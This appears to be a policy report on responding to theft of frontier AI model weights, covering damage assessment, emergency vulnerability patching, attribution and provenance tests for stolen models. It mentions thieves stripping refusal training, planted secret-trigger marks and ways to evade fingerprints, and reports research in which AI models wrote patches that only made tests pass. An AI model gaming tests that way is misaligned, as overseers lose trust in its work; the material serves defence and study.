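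The assessment should list tasks and success rates, because a developer's own label is too coarse. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can produce working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support that rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy bears mostly on the second criterion, but someone deciding which software to fix needs to know more about the first.

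It should also run the same tests on the best model that anyone can download, because the theft adds only the capabilities that model lacks. In 2025, AISI found that openly available models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones. Later tests showed a narrower gap, but AISI cautioned that open models might not match the jump that began with Mythos Preview. Because the gap changes, the comparison needs fresh results at the time of the theft.

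A damage assessment is most likely to start from nothing when the stolen model is unreleased. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, warns that American leaders might learn what such a model can do only after China has stolen it. Anthropic's current policy partly reduces this danger. Its published risk reports must cover an unreleased model in internal use if the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier models from misalignment (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or from automated research. The reports might not cover a model that had advanced mainly in hacking.

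Developers and governments should therefore have the tests ready before a theft. AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, then tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it in four days. A government that starts building its test network after the theft will get the results too late to help with the first fixes. Hacking ability is also easier to measure than the ability to help with biological weapons, since the model either takes over the network or fails to. Tests for biological weapons have to use safer substitutes for the real task, so they leave a wider range of estimates.

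### How soon the thief can use it

"Time to use" needs a definition, because a thief can get a first answer from the model long before building a program around it. The thief has to move the file to a data center, adapt software to run the model, remove the training that makes it refuse requests, and build the tools it needs for hacking. A team that already runs similar models could plausibly get a first answer within days. Reliable attacks would plausibly take weeks. These estimates are judgments, since no state has published its experience of doing this. How many copies the thief can run at once depends on its computing power.

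The Zero Energy results suggest that preparation would take most of that time. Once the model and its tools work, an attack on that kind of network could take less than a day.

The best-known attempt to measure the damage from espionage as time saved concerns Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed American atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that the Soviets got their bomb six months to two years sooner because of him. The Nuclear Museum reports that some experts put the gain at one to two years. In an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist on the project, put it at one or two years at most.

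Even after Soviet scientists had published the secret record, the upper estimate of how much espionage had helped the bomb project was still four times the lower one. The people who knew the most also had reputations at stake. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that the bomb had succeeded because of their material, and the scientists released the record to show what they had achieved themselves. After a weight theft, a developer under pressure from investors would have similar reasons to favor a low estimate of the damage, and a government seeking tougher penalties would have similar reasons to favor a high one.

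The length of the delay in the Fuchs case doesn't apply to stolen weights. Fuchs gave the Soviets knowledge that helped them avoid false trails, but they still had many problems to solve, including building reactors and making plutonium. Someone who steals weights already has the finished product. The Fuchs case is closer to the theft of research notes, which still leaves a rival with a model to train. If weights and notes were stolen in one operation, the assessment should estimate the delay for each separately, perhaps in weeks for the weights and months for the notes. How those months affect a country's lead is a question for national AI strategy.

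### A finding that others can use

Most people who receive an assessment will read only its first page. That page should say how capable the stolen model is, how much of it was taken, how soon the thief could use it and how confident the assessors are, each with a range. The invented example below assumes an unreleased model about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, an uncapped network connection and a six-hour gap in the logs.

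| Part of the finding | Best estimate | Range | What would narrow the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Takes over a hardened company network without human help | Somewhat weaker if the thief compressed the model heavily; stronger with expert operators | Tests of compressed copies, and of the model with experts guiding it |
| Completeness | All the weights, in compressed form | An unusable fragment to the full file with research notes | The internet provider's traffic records for the missing hours |
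| Time to use | Three weeks to reliable attacks | Five days to three months | Evidence on whether inference code also left |
| Confidence that the thief has a usable copy | 70 percent | 50 to 85 percent | Signs of the model in use |

The confidence figure has its own range because competent analysts can interpret the same gap in the logs differently. Reporting only the 70 percent would hide that disagreement. The 70 percent also doesn't apply to every row. The capability estimate can be much firmer than the rest because it comes from tests on the developer's own copy of the model.

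Different readers need different parts of these ranges. People who fix software should plan for a complete model and five days, because an unnecessary fix usually does little harm. A government considering penalties should rely on what investigators can show. Each version of the finding also needs a date and a deadline for the next version, since the provider's traffic records could arrive a week later and settle whether the weights left at all.

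## Emergency patching of software the stolen model could attack

The developer can also use its own copy of the stolen model to search important software for the flaws that the thief's copy would find. This is the defenders' one real advantage. A patching surge is a time-limited emergency effort in which AI developers, software makers and governments use the model to find these flaws, then fix them and get the fixes installed. A surge can begin when a theft is only suspected.

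The model mainly speeds up finding vulnerabilities. People still do most of the checking, fixing and installing, and the thief needs only one working route into a target system. On the planning assumption that reliable attacks could begin after five days, few fixes will be ready in time, so the order in which people make them matters a great deal.

### Evidence from Project Glasswing

The closest thing to a patching surge so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026. It gave makers of important software access to the model Mythos Preview so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally capable model. Within about a month, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

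Outsiders can follow only the open-source part of the project. Anyone can read the code of open-source software, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for this part showed these totals on November 2.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Anthropic's models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
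| Flaws that maintainers received reports about | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws with a published fix | 629 |

By these figures, maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic reported. News coverage used a lower count of fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cited the security company VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, which makes the fixed share about 4 percent. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German technology site KIberblick, explains the difference. Maintainers have released fixes for all 629 flaws, but only 217 of them have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The 12 percent figure is therefore the better measure of how much software is safer.

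Both percentages probably understate what maintainers will eventually fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 2,736 entries in the ledger on September 8 and 7,349 on November 2, so many of the reports must be recent. Still, 12 percent after seven months would be a poor result in an emergency.

### Choosing software and scanning it

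A patching surge should start with flaws people already know about. On November 2, maintainers had reports of 4,458 flaws with no known fix. A thief who stole Anthropic's model that day could have found many of them, and maintainers could have started repairing them without a new scan.

Someone has to choose which software new scans will cover. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations in May 2026 to begin with internet-facing systems, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. That is good general advice, but after a theft, officials should add whatever the suspected thief is likely to target, which for a state would include telephone networks and defense suppliers. They should also favor components that many other programs contain, because one fix then protects all of them.

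Patching can stall because much of this software is not open source. An AI developer can search a program for vulnerabilities far better with its source code, so the company that owns the code has to share it or run the model itself. Lawyers could spend weeks negotiating either arrangement. The developer and the largest software companies should sign these contracts before any theft.

Scanning is quick by comparison. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects in a few months. A developer should scan with the exact model version the thief took, with its safeguards off, and scan the most important software many times.

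The government could interrupt this step by accident. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licenses before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Officials may want a similar order after a theft. It wouldn't affect the thief's copy, but it would take the model away from people using it to repair software. Any such order should exempt the patching surge.

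### Confirming and reporting the flaws

Someone then has to check which candidate vulnerabilities are real. By October 2026, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed about 6,000. It named human checking as its bottleneck in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of what they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it or its maintainers don't plan to fix it. Severity is less certain, because by May reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for 62 percent.

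Anthropic has tried to get around the bottleneck by sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them, but the maintainers must then check the reports themselves, and they may have even less time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still undecided.

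A report that includes a working demonstration of the attack takes much less time to check. KIberblick runs its own AI search for flaws and includes a demonstration with each report. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. These figures are self-reported and the sample is small. But a model that can build attacks can also build demonstrations, so reports submitted during a surge should have to include one wherever possible.

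By convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the maintainer 90 days before publishing it. A thief could attack for most of that time. But a shorter deadline wouldn't help maintainers write fixes faster, and some have already asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time.

Reporting flaws can also inform the thief. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. China's 2021 rules require companies that supply network products there to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours. If China is the suspect, planners need to know which software makers must comply. A sudden increase in reports from one AI developer would also suggest that it had discovered the theft. A developer that already sends thousands of reports a month could send more without attracting much notice.

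### Why finding more flaws does not help

The next step is to write and test a fix. Anthropic says this takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds. That would be fast enough for many purposes if each maintainer had only one such flaw to fix.

Suppose a project's volunteers can fix ten flaws a week, and one in ten reported flaws is dangerous. The table shows their progress after ten weeks.

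| Reports per week | Fixes per week | Order of work | Flaws fixed | Flaws waiting | Dangerous flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | As they arrive | 100 | 400 | 10 of 50 |
| 100 | 10 | As they arrive | 100 | 900 | 10 of 100 |
| 50 | 20 | As they arrive | 200 | 300 | 20 of 50 |
| 50 | 10 | Dangerous ones first | 100 | 400 | 50 of 50 |

If the number of reports doubles, the queue more than doubles and the number of fixes stays the same. Twice as many people writing fixes would produce twice as many fixes. Sorting the reports well works even better in this example, because the volunteers fix every dangerous flaw without extra staff.

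Reports have also outpaced fixes in Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that by May 22 maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97 of the reported flaws. From then until November 2, they received about 149 more reports and fixed about 23 more flaws each week. At that rate of fixing, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the flaws already reported, even if no more arrived.

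Sorting the flaws is hard because the models rate too many as serious. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings high or critical, whereas maintainers gave that rating to 51.3 percent. In November 2026, the French site Clubic reported a VulnCheck estimate that attackers have exploited only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. If that share applied to 5,000 reported flaws, attackers would exploit about 70.

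But nobody can pick out those 70 in advance. The 1.4 percent also comes from a time when skilled people had to write most attacks, and a stolen model would make that work much easier. Flaws should therefore be sorted by what an attacker could do with them, which the developer can test with its own copy of the model.

Companies that pay people to fix their own code work much faster than volunteers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, which Krebs on Security reported was more than in any earlier full year. Volunteers aren't always slow. The Linux project, where large companies pay many of the contributors, fixed more than a thousand kernel flaws in one month, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Governments and AI developers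 could pay for engineers to join the most important small projects now, since engineers new to the code are little help in the first week.

AI can also write fixes, with mixed results. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the password company 1Password, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws. Their paper, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, reports that neither model often produced a complete fix. The models tended to close only some of the routes to a flaw, or to add a check that made the tests pass without removing the cause. The researchers chose hard cases, and newer models are probably better. Even so, an engineer who knows the code should review each fix, and the developer should have its strongest model attack the repaired version before release.

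### Getting fixes installed

A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to locate the flaw. The stolen model would do this quickly, so organizations would have little time to install each fix before the thief could exploit the flaw.

On June 10, 2026, CISA shortened patching deadlines for US federal civilian agencies by issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04. Agencies must fix the most urgent flaws within three days, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. Urgency depends on whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. In some cases agencies must also check whether someone broke in before the fix was installed, which would be especially useful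 after a theft.

The catalog is weak for this purpose because it won't include a flaw that only the thief has secretly used. CISA can issue emergency directives, and it should draft one now that treats flaws from a surge as if attackers were already using them.

The rules also reach some private companies. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, required those services to follow matching rules by December 7. CISA only encourages everyone else to follow the directive (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*). Britain's NCSC responded to the AI Security Institute's network test on December 1 by urging organizations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

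Most organizations are far slower than this. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that Moody's, the credit-rating company, had found a typical delay of three months in fixing flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Tenable, which sells vulnerability-management software, cites Verizon data showing that organizations fully fixed a smaller share of flaws in 2025 than the 38 percent they fixed in 2024. Organizations delay because a fix can break other software and because some, such as hospitals, can't restart their systems whenever they like. During a surge, hundreds of fixes would arrive at once, with less testing than usual.

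Some systems will never get a fix. The manufacturer may have gone out of business, or the software may be part of a factory controller that runs for thirty years. Owners can disconnect such a system from the internet, let only a few other machines communicate with it, and watch its traffic for anything unusual. If none of this is possible, they may have to replace it, and the NCSC has warned that some old technology may no longer be viable. These measures take longer than a surge, but they also work against flaws that defenders haven't found.

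### Would the thief find the same flaws?

A patching surge protects against the thief only if defenders find the same flaws the thief does. Security researchers call it rediscovery or collision when two parties independently find the same flaw.

Two 2017 studies measured how often human researchers independently find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND) studied about 200 exploits for previously unknown flaws and estimated that an outsider would find and disclose 5.7 percent of such flaws in a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris) examined more than 4,300 flaws in products such as browsers and phone software and found that 15 to 20 percent had a second discoverer within a year. At rates like these, a surge of emergency patching would be nearly useless, because the thief would mostly find different flaws.

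AI models appear to overlap much more in the flaws they find. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten small, cheap models could find 95 real flaws that their company's AI system had already found. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and the ten models together found 85. The researchers told each model which files to examine, which made the task easier. The sample also contained only flaws that an AI had already found, so it left out any that AI tends to miss.

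Other results are less encouraging. In *HoF-Bench*, the median model found 81 percent of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31 percent of those in C, the language of much of the software that operating systems and networks depend on. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six flaws linked to Mythos, again pointing them to the right file. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. Defenders with only a weaker public model would therefore miss much of what a stolen frontier model could find.

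After a theft, the defenders and the thieves have the same model, so the flaws they find should overlap more than those found by different models. The closest evidence comes from repeated scans by the same model. In *HoF-Bench*, one scan found on average 68 percent of the flaws found in four. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran each model five times on the same code. All five runs found 85 percent of the flaws that a conventional scanning tool had also found, but only 14 percent of the models' additional findings, many of which may have been false alarms.

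Defenders can improve their odds by scanning more often than the thief. The table assumes that each scan has the same independent chance of finding a flaw.

| Chance that one scan finds the flaw | Chance that ten scans all miss it |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | 3 percent |
| 10 percent | 35 percent |
| 1 percent | 90 percent |

Ten scans find nearly all the easy flaws but few of the hard ones. The thief would also miss most of the hard flaws, but there may be a great many of them, and the thief needs only a few. Skilled operators can also direct the model to places that a standard scan neglects, so the overlap between the flaws that the defender and the thief find may be lower than these figures suggest.

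Even a large overlap isn't enough to protect the thief's targets. Suppose the surge finds 70 percent of the flaws the thief finds, maintainers fix half of those in time, and the targets install 60 percent of the fixes. The targets are then protected against 21 percent of the flaws the thief finds. Raising the share found to 90 percent would increase this only to 27 percent, while instead raising the share fixed in time to 80 percent would increase it to 34 percent.

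Patching even 21 percent of flaws can still seriously hinder the thief, because many attacks combine several flaws and fail if any one of them is fixed. If an attack needs three flaws and each has an independent 21 percent chance of being closed, the attack fails about half the time. The thief then has to find a replacement, which takes time and creates more chances of detection.

### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

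The closest precedent is a theft of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, never publicly identified, began posting some of the tools online and offering others for sale. In January 2017 the group advertised tools for attacking Windows.

One of the stolen tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files and let an attacker take over a machine without its user doing anything. The NSA had used it for more than five years, according to Nakashima and Timberg's 2017 *Washington Post* article, *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose. Then it did.* When the agency learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft about the flaw.

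Microsoft postponed its February release of security fixes and published a fix for this flaw on March 14. The Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue a month later, on April 14. On May 12, hackers released WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files, demanded payment, and used EternalBlue to spread to other computers. The American and British governments later concluded that the hackers worked for North Korea. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread that day by registering a web address that the program checked before running.

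When WannaCry struck, the fix had been available for 59 days. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the fix. Microsoft also released emergency fixes for older versions such as Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting. Six weeks after WannaCry, another program, NotPetya, used EternalBlue along with stolen passwords and caused damage that the White House put at more than $10 billion. Once NotPetya was inside one machine on a network, the passwords let it spread to others that had the fix.

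This case went well until users had to install the patch. The NSA knew which flaw needed fixing, and Microsoft had the money and staff to fix it. If the agency had kept quiet, the Shadow Brokers would have published EternalBlue when no fix existed, and the damage would probably have been far worse. A patching surge after a weight theft would involve thousands of possible flaws, many of them in projects maintained by a few volunteers, and it would still depend on the same users to install the fixes.

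A state that kept a stolen model secret would probably also use it quietly, so most organizations would not face an outbreak like WannaCry unless the weights became public.

### Flaws that governments have kept for themselves

Intelligence agencies keep some of the software flaws they find secret so that they can use them. In the United States, several agencies decide together which flaws to keep secret, under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the rules for this process in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. Officials weigh how useful a flaw is for intelligence against the danger to people who use the software. Among other things, they consider how likely someone else is to discover the flaw.

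A weight theft would change that last judgment for every flaw in the collection at once. An official might accept a 6 percent annual chance that an adversary will find a flaw, which is close to RAND's estimate for human researchers, but refuse to accept a 60 percent chance. The 60 percent figure is invented, but it is plausible for a flaw that the stolen model can find easily.

The government can run the stolen model on software with flaws it has kept secret, to check whether the model finds them. It should do this on its own machines so that the AI developer doesn't learn what it is looking for. If the model finds a flaw within a few scans, the government should report it to the software's maker immediately, because it has to assume that the thief will find the flaw too. These reports should take priority over others, since the government already knows that the flaws work in a real attack.

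The model's failure to find a flaw is weaker evidence, because the thief might use the model more skillfully. There is also a serious case for keeping some of these flaws, because an agency may be using one to get into the thief's network, where it could learn whether the thief has a working copy of the model. If the agency reports that flaw, it may lose the access within weeks. Officials could reasonably keep a flaw if the model repeatedly misses it and it provides intelligence about the theft, as long as they review the decision every month. They should disclose the other flaws they hold in widely used software. Choosing the test and the officials in advance would avoid a long argument between agencies while the thief is at work.

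### Encryption takes longer

A patching surge fixes bugs in particular programs. A model might instead find a mathematical weakness in an encryption method, which would affect every program that uses it.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The security of lattice cryptography depends on problems that are extremely hard to solve, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position. Governments are adopting it to replace older methods that a large quantum computer could break. Three of the papers support the security of some kinds of lattice system, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

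The other paper describes an attack that uses a quantum algorithm to solve certain problems on lattices with extra structure in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than the exponential time that designers hope an attacker will need. For example, if the problem size *n* is 1,024, a typical quasi-polynomial function, *n* to the power log₂ *n*, equals 2¹⁰⁰, while a typical exponential function, 2 to the power *n*, equals 2¹⁰²⁴. These functions are not the algorithm's actual running time.

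The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for key exchange and digital signatures. Its report, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), predicts that the attack will improve but advises organizations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST, the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it remained confident in them.

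The unpublished discoveries about current encryption led American officials to urge a faster switch that same week. Britain's cyber agency confirmed that these discoveries are a separate matter. Outsiders can't judge how serious they are, but just knowing that a weakness exists would help a thief who tried to reproduce them with a stolen model.

Replacing cryptographic methods takes years, even when people agree it is necessary. In 2005, researchers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a method for verifying that data is unaltered, but the major browsers did not stop trusting it for websites until 2017. NIST began its search for quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. Its draft schedule from that year allowed some older methods until 2035.

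The switch is slow mainly because both ends of a connection have to support the new encryption method. A bank can't drop the old one while its customers' phones still need it. Some devices have the old method built into their chips, so their owners have to replace the hardware. Even a quick replacement can't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded, since the agency can keep them until it is able to read them.

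A surge can still deal with the most urgent cases. Organizations can list which of their secrets must stay secret for decades and protect those first. They can combine an old and a new cryptographic method, so that an attacker has to break both. The keys that sign software updates should be among the first protected, because a thief who could forge those signatures could send out malicious software disguised as a security fix.

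## Attributing the theft to a state

Attribution means identifying who carried out an operation and who ordered it, with a stated degree of confidence. A government needs attribution to act against the thief, though software makers can fix flaws without it.

### From machines to governments

Investigators need to find out which machines and people copied the weights, which organization those people worked for, and which government, if any, ordered or tolerated the theft.

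| Question | Useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines and people? | Access logs, malware, the servers that received the files, an insider's messages and bank records | Intruders rent servers or take over other people's |
| Which organization? | Tools and servers from earlier operations, intercepted conversations, staff records | Hacking groups share, sell and steal tools |
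| Which government? | Intercepted orders, payments, informants, later use of the model | Contractors sometimes steal first and find a buyer afterwards |

The developer can supply much of the evidence about which machines and people were involved, because the intruder was on its network. Evidence about who ordered the theft usually has to come from spies or intercepted communications. The thief's use of the model may also help identify the state responsible. If the model assists break-ins at foreign ministries, the choice of ministries suggests who wants the results. But several states may want the same secrets, and this evidence appears only after the thief has started using the model.

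Doubt accumulates from one question to the next. Analysts might be 95 percent sure which group broke in, 90 percent sure that the group works for a particular company, and 70 percent sure that a government ordered the company to do it. They should then be only about 60 percent sure of the whole account.

The link to a government is often the weakest part of an attribution. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company. They said i-Soon sometimes hacked at the request of China's security ministries, and sometimes hacked on its own initiative and then tried to sell the ministries what it had stolen. A contractor could steal model weights in the same way, and a government could end up with a model that it never ordered anyone to take.

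The law treats a state that ordered a theft differently from one that tolerated it. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the actions of its own agencies and of groups acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. It isn't responsible for a theft under this rule merely because it knew and did nothing. It may have breached a separate duty to stop harm from its territory, but states disagree about whether that duty is binding in cyberspace. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organizations to support state intelligence work, so Beijing could probably make a company hand over stolen weights. That is a reason to worry about where the weights end up, but it isn't evidence that Beijing ordered the theft.

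### Stating and calculating confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203 defines the probability terms that American intelligence analysts use. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent. The directive treats confidence separately, as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of the evidence. An analyst with excellent sources can have high confidence in a judgment that is only "likely".

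A hypothetical example shows how evidence should change an estimate of who stole the weights. Before examining the intrusion, analysts think there is a 60 percent chance that State A is the thief, given its past operations and its interest in AI. They then find malware and servers that State A's hackers have used before, and judge this evidence 20 times more likely if State A did it than if someone else did. Multiplying the initial odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, by 20 gives 30 to 1, a probability of about 97 percent. An analyst who started at 30 percent would reach only about 90 percent on the same evidence.

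The factor of 20 is correct only if nobody planted the evidence. State A's own operation might leave these traces 80 percent of the time, and another thief's might leave them by coincidence 4 percent of the time. If there is also a 25 percent chance that another thief would try to frame State A, and such attempts would leave the same traces 80 percent of the time, the traces would appear in 23 percent of thefts by others (0.75 × 4 percent + 0.25 × 80 percent). They would then be only about 3.5 times likelier if State A is guilty, and the probability of its guilt would drop from 97 percent to 84 percent.

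| Chance that another thief would frame State A | How much likelier the evidence is if State A did it | Probability that State A did it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 20 times | 97 percent |
| 10 percent | 6.9 times | 91 percent |
| 25 percent | 3.5 times | 84 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.9 times | 74 percent |

More evidence of the same sort adds little, because someone who copied State A's malware could also have rented servers from the same company. Evidence that a forger could not have faked helps much more. For example, an intercepted conversation that is ten times more likely if State A is guilty would raise the probability of its guilt from 84 percent to 98 percent.

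Investigators can be confident about who the intruder was and still not know whether the intruder has a working model. In the sample damage assessment, they were 84 percent confident that State A was the culprit and 70 percent confident that the thief had a usable copy. Together, these figures imply a probability of only about 59 percent that State A has a usable copy.

Hackers sometimes frame each other. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of it matched a North Korean tool, and some researchers initially suspected North Korea. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then showed that the matching part did not fit the rest of the program, so someone had forged it. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A model good at hacking could probably produce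 a more consistent forgery, so a thief's operations with the stolen model could be harder to attribute than the theft.

### Comparing weights

A provenance test can help show whether a suspicious model derives from the stolen one, but not who stole the weights, since a company running them may have bought them.

An investigator who has both models' weights can start by comparing the files. If they are identical, one model is a copy of the other. If the thief has trained the copy further, the investigator can treat each set of weights as a long list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. The result is close to 1 for near-copies and usually close to 0 for models trained separately.

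Heavy retraining weakens this test. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to modified versions of Meta's Llama 2. The similarity stayed above 0.99 after up to 1.8 billion tokens of additional training, but fell to about 0.5 after 500 billion or more. A thief can also rearrange a model's internal units without changing its output, which disrupts a direct comparison.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared how the models process text, using attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. They entered pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect", and recorded how attention shifted. Every retrained version of Llama 2 scored above 0.98 for similarity to the original, while unrelated model families scored below 0.22.

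Other measures of internal activity separate models less clearly. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, none derived from another, and found similarities from 0.61 to 0.80. Under an established test, only scores below 0.5 indicate that models are unrelated. One model scored closer to a separately trained model than to its own fine-tuned version. Tang and colleagues think models become alike because they learn from similar data.

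They also found that a popular formula for these scores is flawed. It gave 0.976 for two sets of random numbers, while a corrected version gave 0.001. Zhang and colleagues use the flawed formula on their attention data, so an investigator should check those results with the corrected version before accusing anyone.

### Fingerprints in behavior

Usually the investigator can't access the suspect model's weights and can only send it prompts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, designed a fingerprint for this situation. They pick two random tokens, then use a search algorithm to find a prompt after which the original model only slightly prefers one of them as the next token. They repeat this for many pairs. A modified copy should keep most of these slight preferences, while an unrelated model should match about half of them by chance.

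With 100 independent pairs, a model choosing at random would match 70 or more only about once in 25,000 attempts. Real models don't choose at random, so Hu and colleagues set their threshold by testing models they knew were unrelated. They tried the method on 693 modified versions of five openly available models and detected most of them, with almost no false alarms. The versions they missed had often lost much of their general ability, which would make them less useful to a thief.

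General resemblance is much weaker evidence. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the tokens that 32 models ranked highest for 250 prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.22, fine-tuned models averaged 0.39 against the models they were built from, and models that shared training data but no weights averaged 0.48. Correcting for shared vocabulary nearly eliminates the difference between the last two averages, each of which covers only three pairs. But frontier developers train on much of the same text, so a rival's model could resemble the stolen one without being derived from it.

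### Marks planted in advance

A developer can also train a model to give a particular odd answer to a secret phrase. If a suspect model gives the same answer, coincidence is very unlikely. This test needs only a few questions, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it can't protect a checkpoint stolen before the developer planted the mark, and a thief who suspects a mark can try to train it away.

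A planted mark may not distinguish theft from distillation. *How to catch a distilled model* describes hidden signatures designed to pass from a model to any other model trained on its outputs. These help catch distillers, but finding one wouldn't prove that anyone took the weights. A planted response to a long secret phrase is less likely to spread this way, because a distiller would have to enter the phrase by chance to record the response. Developers could plant both types of mark. They could also give the copy in each data center its own secret phrase, so that they could tell which data center a recovered model was stolen from.

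### The training-order test

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for identifying copies of a model that needs no mark. Developers usually shuffle their training data into a random order, and models retain what they saw late in training a little better than what they saw early. A copy therefore carries a faint record of the original's training order, which an independently trained model would not share even if it were trained on the same data.

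The developer takes a large sample of its training examples and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. It then calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the examples' positions in the training run. For an independent model, any correlation is due to chance. The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as the one observed.

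The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. The strength of the evidence grows roughly with the correlation times the square root of the number of examples. A correlation of 0.01 across 10,000 examples is almost no evidence, because one at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. Across a million examples, the p-value for the same correlation is less than 1 in 10²³.

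Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most 1 in 100 million for all but six. Four of the exceptions were versions of the smallest Pythia model tested, and three of those predicted text much worse than the original, so the changes that hid their origin had also damaged them. The test also showed that one widely used Pythia model was evidently trained on a different version of the dataset than its documentation states.

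The test works best if the suspect's interface shows the probability of each token, but it can also work from ordinary answers. A harder version uses only text that someone else has collected, such as posts from a suspicious account. The developer repeats the last part of its training several times, with the data reordered each time, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. A few hundred tokens can be enough. But with the small models in that experiment, the test stopped being able to identify the model once the other party had fine-tuned it on about 1 percent as many documents as in the original training. Each repeat of the last 1 percent of a $200 million training run would also cost about $2 million.

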